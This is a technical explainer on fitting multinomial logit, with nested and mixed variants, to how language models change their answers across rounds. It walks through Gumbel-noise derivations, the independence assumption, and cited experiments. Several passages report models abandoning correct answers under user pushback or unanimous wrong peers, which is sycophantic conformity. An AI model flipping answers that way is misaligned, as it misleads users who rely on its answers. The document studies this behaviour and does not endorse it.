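# Multinomial logit models of how language models change their answers, and when nested or mixed logit is needed

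## What it means to model a change of answer as a choice

A large language model may change its answer when asked the same question again. Suppose it answers B to a multiple-choice question, and the user then asks it to think again or shows it other language models' answers. It may switch to A, stay at B, or say "don't know". Multinomial logit, a statistical model that economists took up in the 1970s to predict choices such as whether people drive to work or take the bus, treats the second reply as a choice. Each available answer has a score, chance raises or lowers each score, and the language model gives the answer with the highest total. Researchers have begun to use multinomial logit to forecast how answers spread through groups of language models. The forecasts rely on an assumption about how answers compete with one another, which often fails for human choices.

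Language models often change their answers, at least on questions where they are unsure. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 exam-style questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They kept the questions on which the copies disagreed, which left 5,200 pairs of a copy and a question, and had every copy answer again. The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone and 47% when they saw the others' answers. More than half of the answers that changed after a copy saw the others' (1,342 of 2,436) also changed when it reconsidered alone, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of the 47% to conformity.

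These percentages depend heavily on the setup. Questions chosen for disagreement will show more switching than ordinary ones. On the same benchmark, the share of answers that changed on mere reconsideration ran from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Wording also matters. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a flip rate as "a reading from an instrument whose settings are usually implicit", and compares each conversation with an otherwise identical copy without the user's pushback. A useful model of answer changes must therefore include these conditions as inputs.

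### States and transition probabilities

The state is the answer, or class of answers, that a language model currently gives. A transition probability is the chance that the next answer is j when the current answer is i. The transition matrix has one row for each current answer, containing the probabilities of every possible next answer, so each row sums to 1.

The counts from Hao and colleagues are enough to build one for plain reconsideration. About 1,918 of the 5,200 first answers were correct and 3,282 were wrong.

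| Current answer | Next: correct | Next: same wrong answer | Next: new wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76% | – | 24% |
| Wrong | 22% | 55% | 23% |

Of the moves away from a wrong answer, half (744) ended at another wrong answer. A matrix with only two states, "correct" and "wrong", would count all 744 as no change. Modellers therefore have to decide how finely to divide answers into states before they do any statistics.

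A transition matrix with only two states, correct and wrong, can project accuracy over repeated rounds. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, repeated a prompt such as "Think again" over nine turns, counted the moves between the two states, and used the resulting rates to project accuracy. In the table above, accuracy starts at 37%, and one round of reconsideration brings it to 0.37 × 0.76 + 0.63 × 0.22, or about 42%. This matches what Hao and colleagues observed because the rates come from that round. If the same rates held in later rounds, accuracy would reach 45% after the second and eventually settle at about 48%, which is the wrong-to-correct rate divided by the sum of the two switching rates.

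That "if" is the Markov assumption that the next answer depends only on the current one. It is doubtful for a long conversation, because an answer that has survived five challenges is probably firmer than one that has survived none, and the earlier turns are still in the language model's input. He and colleagues fitted their matrix on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. In one comparison, on maths questions, its prediction of accuracy at turn ten was off by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. These forecasts are decent, but a forecast of average accuracy can be right even when the histories of individual answers matter a good deal.

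The design of some experiments avoids part of the problem. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), only the latest answer goes back into the language model, so for any one question the model has no older answers to draw on. *MarkovScale* (2026) makes the assumption about the sequence of correct and wrong answers and defends it by the accuracy of the resulting predictions.

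### From probabilities to utilities

In an invented example, a language model that currently answers B has just seen its peers' answers. Its next answer will be B with probability 0.6, A with probability 0.3 and "don't know" with probability 0.1. The odds of B against A are 0.6 divided by 0.3, or 2. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.69 nats. Log-odds of zero mean that two answers are equally likely. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so separate influences that multiply the odds can be added in the log-odds.

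Now set "don't know" at zero and measure the others against it. B has log-odds of ln 6, about 1.79, and A has ln 3, about 1.10. These numbers can serve as utilities. To get back to probabilities, take the exponential of each utility, which gives weights of 6, 3 and 1, and divide each weight by their sum:

P(j) = exp(utility of j) / sum of exp(utility) over all available answers

This is the softmax function. Language models also use it internally to pick the next word, but here it describes whole answers and implies nothing about how the model works internally. Only differences between utilities affect the probabilities, because adding 5 to every utility multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels. The statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) therefore fixes one category at zero as the reference level.

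Suppose also that each peer who answers A adds 0.5 to the utility of A. Two such peers add 1, which multiplies A's weight by 2.72, from 3 to about 8.2. The probabilities become 0.54 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.07 for "don't know". B and "don't know" are both less likely than before, but B is still exactly six times as likely as "don't know".

So far the utilities are just a way of rewriting probabilities. A random utility model adds an assumption about where the probabilities come from: each option has a fixed utility plus random noise, and the option with the highest total is chosen. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (Feng, Li and Wang, 2015) explains that different distributions of the noise give different choice models. Independent Gumbel noise, whose distribution is a lopsided bell curve, gives exactly the softmax formula. "Utility" here means a number inferred from a language model's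 answers, and doesn't imply that the language model wants anything.

### Why not simply tabulate?

With enough data, a table of observed transitions can be used without any theory, but the table grows quickly. A question with four options and "don't know" has five states, so the transition matrix has four free probabilities in each row and 20 in total. If the language model also sees the answers of four peers, those peers can be divided among the five answers in 70 ways, each of which needs its own matrix. That makes 1,400 probabilities for a single question and a single prompt. A simple choice model could use just six parameters: four baseline utilities (with "don't know" set to zero), a bonus for the current answer, and an effect per agreeing peer.

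In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) give two reasons for using a choice model in networks of language models. First, they argue that fitting the transition probabilities directly scales poorly as the number of settings and neighbours grows, and that it hides the structure. Second, a fitted utility function can give predictions for untested combinations of prompt and neighbours, whereas a table of transition probabilities has no entries for them.

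The numbers are also easier to interpret. Researchers can check a result such as "each agreeing peer multiplies the odds by 1.65" and compare it across language models. They already interpret logit coefficients this way for choices that a language model makes once. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits multinomial logit to choices between options with different features and converts the coefficients into a willingness to pay for each feature.

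Six numbers can replace 1,400 only if the peers' effects add up in the way the utility function assumes, and forecasts for untried conditions depend on that assumption most. With plenty of data and few conditions, the table may work just as well. In the one comparison that Jain and colleagues report, forecasts with and without the choice model were close.

### From handwriting samples to networks of language models

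The idea of a score plus noise comes from psychology. L. L. Thurstone wanted to measure how people compare things such as two samples of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he supposed that each sample sets off a "discriminal process" in the observer, whose nature he left open, and that this process varies from one occasion to the next. The same person may therefore prefer one sample today and the other tomorrow. He noted in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931) that if two samples are nearly equal, the better one will be preferred in only a slight majority of repeated comparisons. Thurstone's noise followed the normal distribution, which leads to probit, a close relative of logit.

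R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, started from the probabilities themselves. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), he took as an axiom that the odds between two options stay the same when further options become available. It follows that each option has a positive strength, and its probability is that strength divided by the sum of the strengths of all available options. Decision Science News, in its obituary of Luce, calls this the ratio rule. If each strength is written as the exponential of a utility, the ratio rule is softmax. The economists Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that every model of Luce's kind can also be derived from some random utility model.

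Daniel McFadden, an economist then at Berkeley, turned this into a working method. He later wrote in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. His paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* circulated in 1972 and was published in 1974. In his approach, the utilities depend on things an analyst can measure, such as the time and cost of a journey, and the analyst uses observed choices to estimate how much each one matters. This work won him a share of the 2000 Nobel prize in economics.

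McFadden also reinterpreted the noise. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists took individual choice to be random in itself, whereas McFadden treated each person's choice as determined and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know. The formulas are the same under both interpretations because, as McFadden (1976) pointed out in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, one subject who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of subjects whose utility functions are fixed but differ from each other.

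Both readings seem to apply to language models. Hao and colleagues ran five copies of GPT-4o with identical prompts at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the output, and the copies still disagreed on 1,048 of the 4,900 questions. This disagreement is noise in Thurstone's sense. But when thousands of questions are pooled, the noise also includes differences in difficulty and phrasing that no variable records. The distinction matters when deciding how to repair a logit model that fits badly.

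In November 2025, Jain and colleagues applied the method to changes of answer. They assign each language model in a network to one of three states (truthful, hallucinating or "don't know") and add Gumbel noise to utilities to derive the probabilities of moving between states.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Under Luce's axiom, now called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Softmax transition probabilities with fixed utilities imply IIA. The economist Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 that it predicts choices incorrectly when two options are near-copies. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, granted that logit was attractive for its computational simplicity but called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

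IIA may also fail for language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested a set of language models against six conditions that economists impose on consistent choice, and IIA was the one they met least well. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested IIA in jev-1.13.0, a commercial system that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. Both works study single choices. A change of answer differs in at least one way that could matter: one of the options is the answer the model has already given, and the model may keep it regardless of the other options. Failures of IIA in single choices probably make failures in changes of answer more likely, but they don't establish them.

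Jain and colleagues wrote that mixed or nested logit can replace softmax if tests reject IIA, but they reported no such test. The two replacements address different faults. Nested logit lets similar answers share part of their noise, which suits a list where two options mean nearly the same thing. Mixed logit averages over coefficients that vary between questions, agents or prompts, which suits pooled data. Choosing between them takes some evidence about why IIA fails. That evidence is hard to get from an experiment that offers the same list every time a question comes up, because it never shows what the odds would have been under another list. Anyone who fits softmax transitions to a language model's answers therefore needs to know what data would reveal that IIA fails for changes of answer, and which replacement that failure would call for.

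## Deriving transition probabilities from Gumbel noise

Suppose a language model has answered B to a four-option question, and the user asks it to answer again. A is the right answer, B and C are wrong, and D is "don't know". Apart from any effect of the current answer, A has a weight of 3 and the other options have a weight of 1. Being the current answer multiplies an option's weight by 5. The weights for the next answer are therefore 3 for A, 5 for B, 1 for C and 1 for D. They sum to 10, so the transition probabilities from B to A, B, C and D are 0.30, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10.

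These invented numbers fill the whole transition matrix:

| Current answer | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C | Next: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 15/18 | 1/18 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| B (wrong) | 3/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| C (wrong) | 3/10 | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 |
| D ("don't know") | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 5/10 |

Utilities are the natural logarithms of the weights. In the row from B, A has a utility of ln 3 (1.10), B has ln 5 (1.61), and C and D have zero. Without noise, B would always be chosen because it has the highest utility. Adding independent standard Gumbel noise to each utility gives the other answers a chance, and B is then chosen with probability exactly 1/2.

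### From noise to softmax

For standard Gumbel noise, the chance that a draw falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Most draws land near zero and the average is 0.58, with a long upper tail. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, uses extreme value theory to motivate Gumbel noise. If a utility reflects the best case among very many possibilities, only a few distributions can describe it, and of these, the Gumbel gives simple choice probabilities. This makes Gumbel noise a convenient and defensible assumption, but it isn't evidence that language models have it.

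The five-step derivation below finds the probability that answer A has the highest total of utility plus Gumbel noise. V is an answer's utility, and w = exp(V) is its weight.

1. Suppose A's total comes out at some value t. B's total is below t if B's noise is below t − V_B. The chance of that is exp(−e^(−(t − V_B))), which equals exp(−w_B e^(−t)), or exp(−5e^(−t)).
2. The same holds for C and D with their own weights. The draws are independent, so the chance that all three rivals fall below t is the product of the three chances. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which gives exp(−7e^(−t)).
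3. A's own total has density 3e^(−t) exp(−3e^(−t)) at t. This is the derivative of the chance that A's total falls below t.
4. A's total could be anywhere, so multiply the results of steps 2 and 3 and integrate over every t. The chance that A wins is the integral of 3e^(−t) exp(−10e^(−t)).
5. Substitute s = e^(−t). The integral becomes that of 3e^(−10s) for s from zero to infinity, which is 3/10.

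The 3 is A's weight and the 10 is the sum of all the weights. With any other utilities, the same steps give P(j) = w_j / (sum of all w), which is softmax.

*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) credits a shorter derivation to Holman and Marley. It uses the fact that minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time has a Gumbel distribution. We can therefore represent the four answers as alarm clocks that ring at random, at average rates of 3, 5, 1 and 1 times an hour. The clock that rings first corresponds to the answer with the highest total. On average, B's clock produces five of the ten rings each hour, so it rings first half the time. The clocks and the noisy utilities are the same model in different units, because applying an increasing transformation to all the totals doesn't change which is highest.

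### Three assumptions about the noise

The derivation assumes that the noise is independent across answers, has the same scale for every answer, and follows a Gumbel distribution. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

The multiplication in step 2 requires the noise terms to be independent. Suppose B and C are two versions of the same mistake and always get the same noise. Then B's total is always 1.61 higher than C's, so C is never chosen. The other three states have weights of 3, 5 and 1, so the row becomes 0.33, 0.56, 0 and 0.11. The probabilities change even though the utilities are the same and each noise term is still standard Gumbel. Jain and colleagues write that Gumbel noise implies IIA, but this is true only if each state gets its own independent draw, which their equation leaves implicit.

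Noise that all the answers share doesn't change which one is chosen, because it raises or lowers every total by the same amount. Yellott points out that this holds for any distribution of the shared noise. So no amount of choice data can identify the distribution of the noise unless the analyst assumes that the noise is independent across answers.

The derivation relies on equal scales, which keep e^(−t) the same in every term so that it factors out of the sum of exponents. Suppose that "don't know" (D) is more sensitive to small changes of wording than the other answers, and that its noise is twice as wide with the same average. D's probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.19, because an answer with a low utility needs an unusually high draw to win, and wider noise makes such draws more common. A modeller who assumed equal scales would misread this as a higher utility for D.

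The exact shape of the noise distribution is harder to detect. Suppose A beats B in 75% of head-to-head choices and B beats C in 75%. The probit model, which assumes normal noise, predicts that A beats C in 91%. Logit multiplies the two odds of 3 to get odds of 9, which is 90%. Telling these two predictions apart would take several thousand repeated choices. For two options, then, the reason to prefer logit over probit is mainly convenience.

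### When is Gumbel the only possibility?

The shape of the noise distribution matters more when the list of options is longer. Holman and Marley had shown that Gumbel noise is sufficient to produce Luce's ratio rule. Luce and Suppes conjectured in 1965 that no other reasonable noise distribution would produce it. Yellott proved this for models in which every option has independent noise from the same distribution.

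The conjecture that only Gumbel noise produces Luce's rule is false for pairs. Luce's rule for pairs requires only that the difference between two noise terms follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. Gumbel noise has this property, but so does at least one unrelated distribution, whose mathematical description fills a page. Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. With three or more options, Gumbel is the only distribution that works if the model must obey Luce's rule on the full list and on every shorter list drawn from it.

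This result depends on the shorter lists. The row 0.30, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 alone cannot show that the noise is Gumbel, because normal noise with slightly different utilities produces the same four probabilities. The two models predict different probabilities when C is removed, so a good fit to a single row is very weak support for the noise assumption.

Yellott also showed that a milder condition implies Gumbel noise. Suppose a person chooses among coffee, tea and milk, and then among ten identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every number of copies and every set of utilities.

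The reason is that the highest of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw shifted up by ln k. If every answer appears k times, each answer's best copy gains the same ln k, so the odds between answers don't change. In the running example, listing each answer twice gives combined weights of 6, 10, 2 and 2, and the row from B stays the same. If the noise had an upper limit instead, then with enough copies every answer's best draw would come close to that limit, and the answer with the highest utility would win almost every time. This argument covers only the case where every answer has the same number of copies. Copying C alone does change the odds between C's meaning and the others, and the assumption of independent noise is much less plausible in that case.

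Because Gumbel noise is lopsided, the probability that an option has the lowest total does not generally follow Luce's rule, which matters when a prompt asks a language model to eliminate the worst answer. Luce proved in 1959 that no model with independent, identically distributed noise can obey his rule both for picking the highest total and for picking the lowest, unless all the options are equally likely. In the running example, B has the lowest total 3.4% of the time, whereas Luce's rule with the strengths inverted (1/3, 1/5, 1 and 1) would give 7.9%. Yellott's remedy is to reverse the signs of the utilities but not of the noise, which restores the 7.9%. Whether a language model follows either rule when it eliminates answers is an empirical question.

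### Which utilities can the data determine?

Adding a constant to every utility changes no choice, so a modeller must fix one zero in each row.

Jain and colleagues set the utility of "don't know" to zero whatever the current state is. In the running example, the row where the current answer is "don't know" has weights 3, 1, 1 and 5, so fixing the last at 1 means dividing them all by 5. This lowers the utilities of the other three answers by ln 5 instead of giving D a bonus for being the current answer. The probabilities are the same, but a reader who compares coefficients across rows could easily conclude that "don't know" isn't sticky.

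Doubling every utility while the noise stays the same, however, squares every weight, so 3, 5, 1 and 1 become 9, 25, 1 and 1. B's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.69, and its odds against A rise from 1.67 to 2.78. The choices stay the same only if the noise scale doubles too. As Betancourt shows, the probabilities depend on each utility divided by the noise scale, so data can determine that ratio but not the utility or the noise scale separately. Modellers usually set the noise scale to 1, which also fixes the scale of the utilities.

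Jain and colleagues write in their appendix that "Utilities are invariant to affine transformations". This is too strong, because an affine transformation can multiply utilities by a constant as well as add one. Their noise has a fixed scale of 1, so only adding the same constant to every utility leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Their estimation procedure is still correct, since it fixes one utility at zero and lets the other coefficients vary freely. But anyone who relied on the claim to rescale fitted utilities before computing transition probabilities would get the wrong probabilities.

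The noise scale also complicates comparisons between language models. Suppose one agreeing peer adds 0.5 to an answer's utility for one model and 1.0 for another. The second model may respond more strongly to peers, or it may have half as much noise. If all its other coefficients are also twice as large, the difference in noise is enough to explain the larger peer effect.

The portfolio experiments in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* show how much the scale of coefficients can differ between models. Twelve language models chose between investments described by expected return and risk, and a logit model estimated each one's coefficients on both. The coefficient on risk for Google's Gemma 4 (31B) was roughly 17 times that for Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B), but Llama was more risk-averse because Gemma's coefficient on return was 38 times Llama's. Dividing the risk coefficient by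 the return coefficient removes the scale. Similarly, in studies of how language models change their answers, a ratio such as "one agreeing peer offsets a third of the pull of the current answer" is safer to compare between models than the raw coefficient on peers.

### What is the noise in a language model?

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, applies softmax, and draws the next token from the resulting probabilities.

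If the whole answer is one token, such as "B", the random utility representation is exact. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves that sampling from the softmax probabilities is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The logits are the utilities, and the temperature is the scale of the noise. This holds even if the sampling software never generates Gumbel noise, because the equivalence concerns only the probabilities.

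Suppose the weights in the row from B come from the logits of four single tokens at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the utilities, so B's probability rises to 0.69. Doubling the temperature replaces each weight with its square root, so B's probability falls to 0.37. As the temperature approaches zero, B's probability approaches 1. The analyst knows the noise scale here, which is almost never the case with human choices. If a provider hides the temperature, the analyst can't separate the scale of the utilities from the scale of the noise.

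Several practical details can spoil the exact result:

- Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share p of the total probability, and discards the rest. With p at 0.75, A and B survive in the running example and C and D drop to zero. Gumbel noise with finite utilities can never produce a probability of zero, so truncation breaks the representation. The portfolio experiments kept the full vocabulary for this reason.
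- One answer can correspond to several tokens, for instance "A" with and without a leading space. The portfolio experiments counted seven such tokens for the label A in Llama 3.1. Adding up their probabilities gives the right total for the label, but the label's combined utility then depends on the temperature. If two tokens with weights of 1.5 each make up A's weight of 3, halving the temperature gives 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5, where a single token would give 9.
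- The softmax covers the whole vocabulary and not just the listed answers. Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the labels. The odds among the labels are unaffected, but a transition model needs either a state for such replies or a rule for discarding them.

Even where the result is exact, it puts no restriction on behaviour within one prompt, because softmax only rewrites the probabilities. The restrictions come from assumptions about how utilities change between prompts. In a transition model, each row comes from a different prompt, because the prompt includes the earlier answer. The sampling step doesn't guarantee that being the current answer multiplies the weight by 5 in every row, or that A's base weight is 3 in every row. It doesn't guarantee IIA either, because changing the option list also changes the prompt.

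Some variation comes from sources other than sampling. The token-level formula has no noise at a temperature of zero, so it cannot explain why Hao and colleagues' copies of GPT-4o gave different answers at that setting.

### When the language model reasons first

Most answer changes of practical interest involve more than one token. The language model may write several paragraphs of reasoning before stating its answer. Each reasoning token is a random draw that changes the scores for all later tokens. The probability of ending at A is therefore the average of its probability after each possible line of reasoning, weighted by how likely that reasoning is.

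Suppose that after answer B, half of the lines of reasoning find the error and half defend the earlier answer. After the first kind, the probabilities for A, B, C and D are 0.55, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10. After the second, they are 0.05, 0.75, 0.10 and 0.10. The average is the same row as before: 0.30, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10. Weights of 3, 5, 1 and 1 still reproduce it, but they no longer correspond to the logits at any step. The average also need not respond to new conditions as a logit model would. For example, a hint that makes the error easier to find may work mainly by changing the mix of the two kinds of reasoning. Mixed logit starts from the fact that averages of logit probabilities need not satisfy IIA.

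The temperature also no longer corresponds to a single noise scale in the final choice. It now affects every token of the reasoning, so lowering it changes which arguments the language model writes as well as which answer it gives.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* therefore limits its exact result to one token without deliberation. The networks that Jain and colleagues study fall outside that limit because their language models give a rationale along with an estimate, and in some experiments go through several rounds of reasoning and self-criticism before committing to an answer. The states are also broad, for example "hallucinating" covers any text that ends in the wrong choice. For such transitions, Gumbel noise is a modelling assumption that has to be justified by its predictions, since the proof for single tokens gives it little support.

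A good fit would not show what causes the randomness. *Equivalent Logit Choice Probabilities from Optimization and Randomization* (Mestieri and Norris, 2026) shows that two opposite kinds of behaviour produce identical logit probabilities. In one, agents add a Gumbel shock to each option's utility and choose the option with the highest total. In the other, they pick at random, subject to a minimum level of utility. The intuition comes from a well-known result that softmax has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most random, of all choice distributions with a given average utility.

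In the row from B, an optimizer's chosen total averages 2.88, against 1.71 for an agent that draws from the same probabilities without regard to the shocks, because only the optimizer favours options with high shocks. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether the noise is Thurstone's chance variation or McFadden's unrecorded detail, which the transition probabilities cannot settle. To find out, a researcher has to record a suspected detail, such as a wording that makes A easier to recognise, and check whether switches to A are more common when it is present.

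## Recording answer changes and fitting the model

To fit a logit model of answer changes, a researcher needs many records, each containing a language model's answer, the conditions under which it answered again, and its next answer. Fitting the model is quick. The researcher's earlier choices about which answers count as the same and what goes into the prompt affect the result most.

### Choosing the states

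The simplest states are the options of a multiple-choice question. Recording them takes no judgement, but option A of one question is unrelated to option A of the next, so anyone who pools questions needs states that keep their meaning from one question to another. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a language model opposing personas and had them discuss a choice between options A and B for ten rounds. The letters had no common meaning across the five datasets, so the researchers recorded only whether the copies agreed. Their states therefore describe the pair and don't show which option either copy chose.

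When questions have a right answer, the states "truthful", "hallucinating" and "don't know" keep their meaning, but merging all the wrong answers into one state changes the utilities. If B and C in the running example are merged into "wrong", the merged state has a weight of 1 + 1 = 2 when the current answer is A or D, and 5 + 1 = 6 when it is B. Being the current state therefore multiplies the weight of "wrong" by 3, but the weights of A and D by 5. A single bonus for the current answer fits the four original states exactly, but not the three that remain after merging.

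Merging B and C into "wrong" can also make a language model's answers seem to depend on its earlier history when each depends only on the one before. This doesn't happen in the example, because B and C are equally sticky and the chance of moving to A is the same from either. Suppose instead that being the current answer multiplies C's weight by 20. The chance of moving to A is then 12% from C and 30% from B. A language model that has stayed "wrong" for several rounds is probably at C, so the longer it stays wrong, the less likely it is to correct itself.

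Opinions raise the same issue. In *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote an argument for one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and a separate call to the same model read the argument and picked the stance. In the best setup, GPT-5.4 recovered the original stance 77.5% of the time. More than half of the errors (11.9 of 22.5 percentage points) turned a moderate stance into the extreme one on the same side. With only three states (agree, neutral and disagree), these errors would all count as no change.

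Free-text answers have to be grouped by meaning, so that "60%" and "three fifths" are one state. A person or another language model judges which answers match, and the judge's mistakes look like changes of answer. If the judge misreads 3% of answers at random, about 6% of unchanged answers will appear to have changed. This error is serious when the true rate of change is low, as with the 8.8% that Hao and colleagues found after a neutral request to answer again. Storing the raw reply and the finest states available is safest, because a researcher can merge states later but can't split them.

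### What to record

Each record needs enough detail to rebuild the conditions of the second answer. An invented log might begin like this:

| Question | Round | Peers' answers shown | Current answer | Next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | none | B | B |
| 17 | 1 | A, A, B, A | B | A |
| 17 | 2 | A, A, A, A | A | A |

The log should also include the model version, the temperature, the exact wording of the request, and whether the earlier reasoning stays in the prompt. When Hao and colleagues paraphrased the prompt that showed GPT-4o its peers' answers on GPQA-Diamond, the share of changed answers fell from 46.5% to 41.4%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share from 39% to 47% when the model reconsidered alone. The order of the peers' answers made little difference. A researcher should either fix these settings or vary them deliberately and include them in the utility.

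Replies that match no option need their own state. Dropping a few of them does no harm, but if a language model mostly refuses to answer when challenged, dropping the refusals makes it appear to keep its original answer more often than it does.

Some providers report the probability of each option along with the chosen answer. Liu and colleagues run 100 trials for each topic and starting stance and average these probabilities, or count answers when a provider doesn't report them. With 100 counted answers, a transition probability near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Averaging probabilities removes the part of this error that comes from sampling the final answer. The text before the answer still varies between trials, so the gain is small when the language model's reasoning has already made one answer nearly certain.

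### A control without peers

Since answers also change without peers, a study of peer influence needs a control. The most basic control is to repeat the question without challenging the answer. In a test by He and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered each of 500 maths questions nine times with no follow-up prompt, and its accuracy moved by at most 2.8 percentage points. Repeated requests to "Think again" lowered accuracy from 40.7% to as little as 30.1%, so the loss comes from the challenge and not from repetition.

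Hao and colleagues use a stricter design. Starting from the same first answer, each copy of GPT-4o answers again under separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their reasoning too. Of the 3,277 answers that the copies kept when reconsidering alone, 960 (29.3%) switched to a peer's answer when the copy saw the peers' answers. The raw rate of change can badly misrepresent peer pressure. Qwen3-Plus changed 48% of its answers after seeing its peers' answers but 74% when it reconsidered alone, so the peers seem to have made it less likely to change.

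When a model reconsiders an answer once without peers, the result is partly random, so an answer it keeps might have changed on another try. A choice model can be fitted to the records with and without peers together, so individual answers don't have to be labeled stable or unstable. The records without peers determine the baseline utilities and the bonus for the current answer, and those with peers determine how much the peers add.

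### Adding peers to the utility

For the running example, a utility with a peer effect looks like this:

V(j) = a_j + s × [1 if j is the current answer, otherwise 0] + b × (share of peers who answer j)

The baseline utilities a_j are ln 3 for A and zero for B, C and D. The bonus s is ln 5. Let the peer coefficient b be 2, so that unanimous peers multiply the weight of their answer by e², or about 7.4. The row from B then depends on what the peers say:

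| Peers' answers | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C | Next: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All A | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Half A, half B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All B | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Without peers, the chance of moving from any other answer to A is 0.30, and the chance of leaving A is 3/18, or 0.17. If the language model keeps answering, A's long-run share of its answers is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.17), or about 0.64. If all its peers always answer A, the share rises to 0.97.

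The long-run shares that a fitted chain predicts can lie far outside the observed range. In He and colleagues' experiment, repeatedly asking Gemini 1.5 Flash "Are you sure?" lowered its accuracy on maths questions from 41.4% to a low of 36.4% over ten turns. The chain fitted to these data predicts a long-run accuracy of 25.8%.

The formula assumes that each additional peer adds the same amount to the utility. Hao and colleagues have good evidence on this because they also constructed the peers' answers. They took 250 questions that GPT-4o had first answered wrongly and varied how many of four peers gave the right answer. Accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In log-odds, the steps are 1.0, 2.3 and 1.7 nats, which are more even than the steps in accuracy. The first correct peer replaced one who gave a stray wrong answer, while the next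 two replaced supporters of the leading wrong answer. Under the formula, replacing a supporter has about twice the effect, because it raises the right answer's utility and also lowers the leading wrong answer's. The fit is rough, but a constant effect per peer looks like a reasonable starting assumption.

The constant may not be the same everywhere. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small language models the answers of six simulated peers. Between zero and six of the peers committed to an answer, and the rest said they were unsure. On average, the language models changed 25.3% of their answers when no peer committed, 31.2% with two, 31.5% with four and 34.9% with six. The pattern differed widely between models. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 7.4% with no committed peers to 30.1% with two and then levelled off, whereas Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly, from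 44.0% with none to 39.4% with six. The committed peers were also evenly divided between right and wrong answers, so a log should record how many peers gave each answer, not just how many committed.

Qu and colleagues conclude that peers mislead language models more easily than they correct them. Compared with a mixed group, unanimous wrong peers raised the share of right answers that became wrong from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimous right peers raised the share of wrong answers that became right from 32.7% to 51.5%. The makeup of the mixed group explains part of the gap. Three of its six peers gave the right answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Changing this group to unanimous wrong peers removes three supporters from the right answer and adds five to a wrong one, a much bigger change than adding three supporters to the right answer. Even a utility with a single peer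 coefficient would therefore produce some asymmetry. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a language model first gets wrong are probably harder.

Both experiments assign the peers' answers, which matters for estimating b. In a live network, the peers often run the same language model and favor the same answers. They would tend to agree even without seeing each other's answers, and a naive fit would count that agreement as influence.

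### Is one step of memory enough?

The Markov assumption discards everything in the prompt except the last answer. The discarded text can be long, since each new token can depend on a context window that can hold about a million tokens (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026, *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*). Testing the assumption requires sequences of at least three answers. Hao and colleagues recorded only one change per condition, so their data can't be used to tell whether earlier answers matter.

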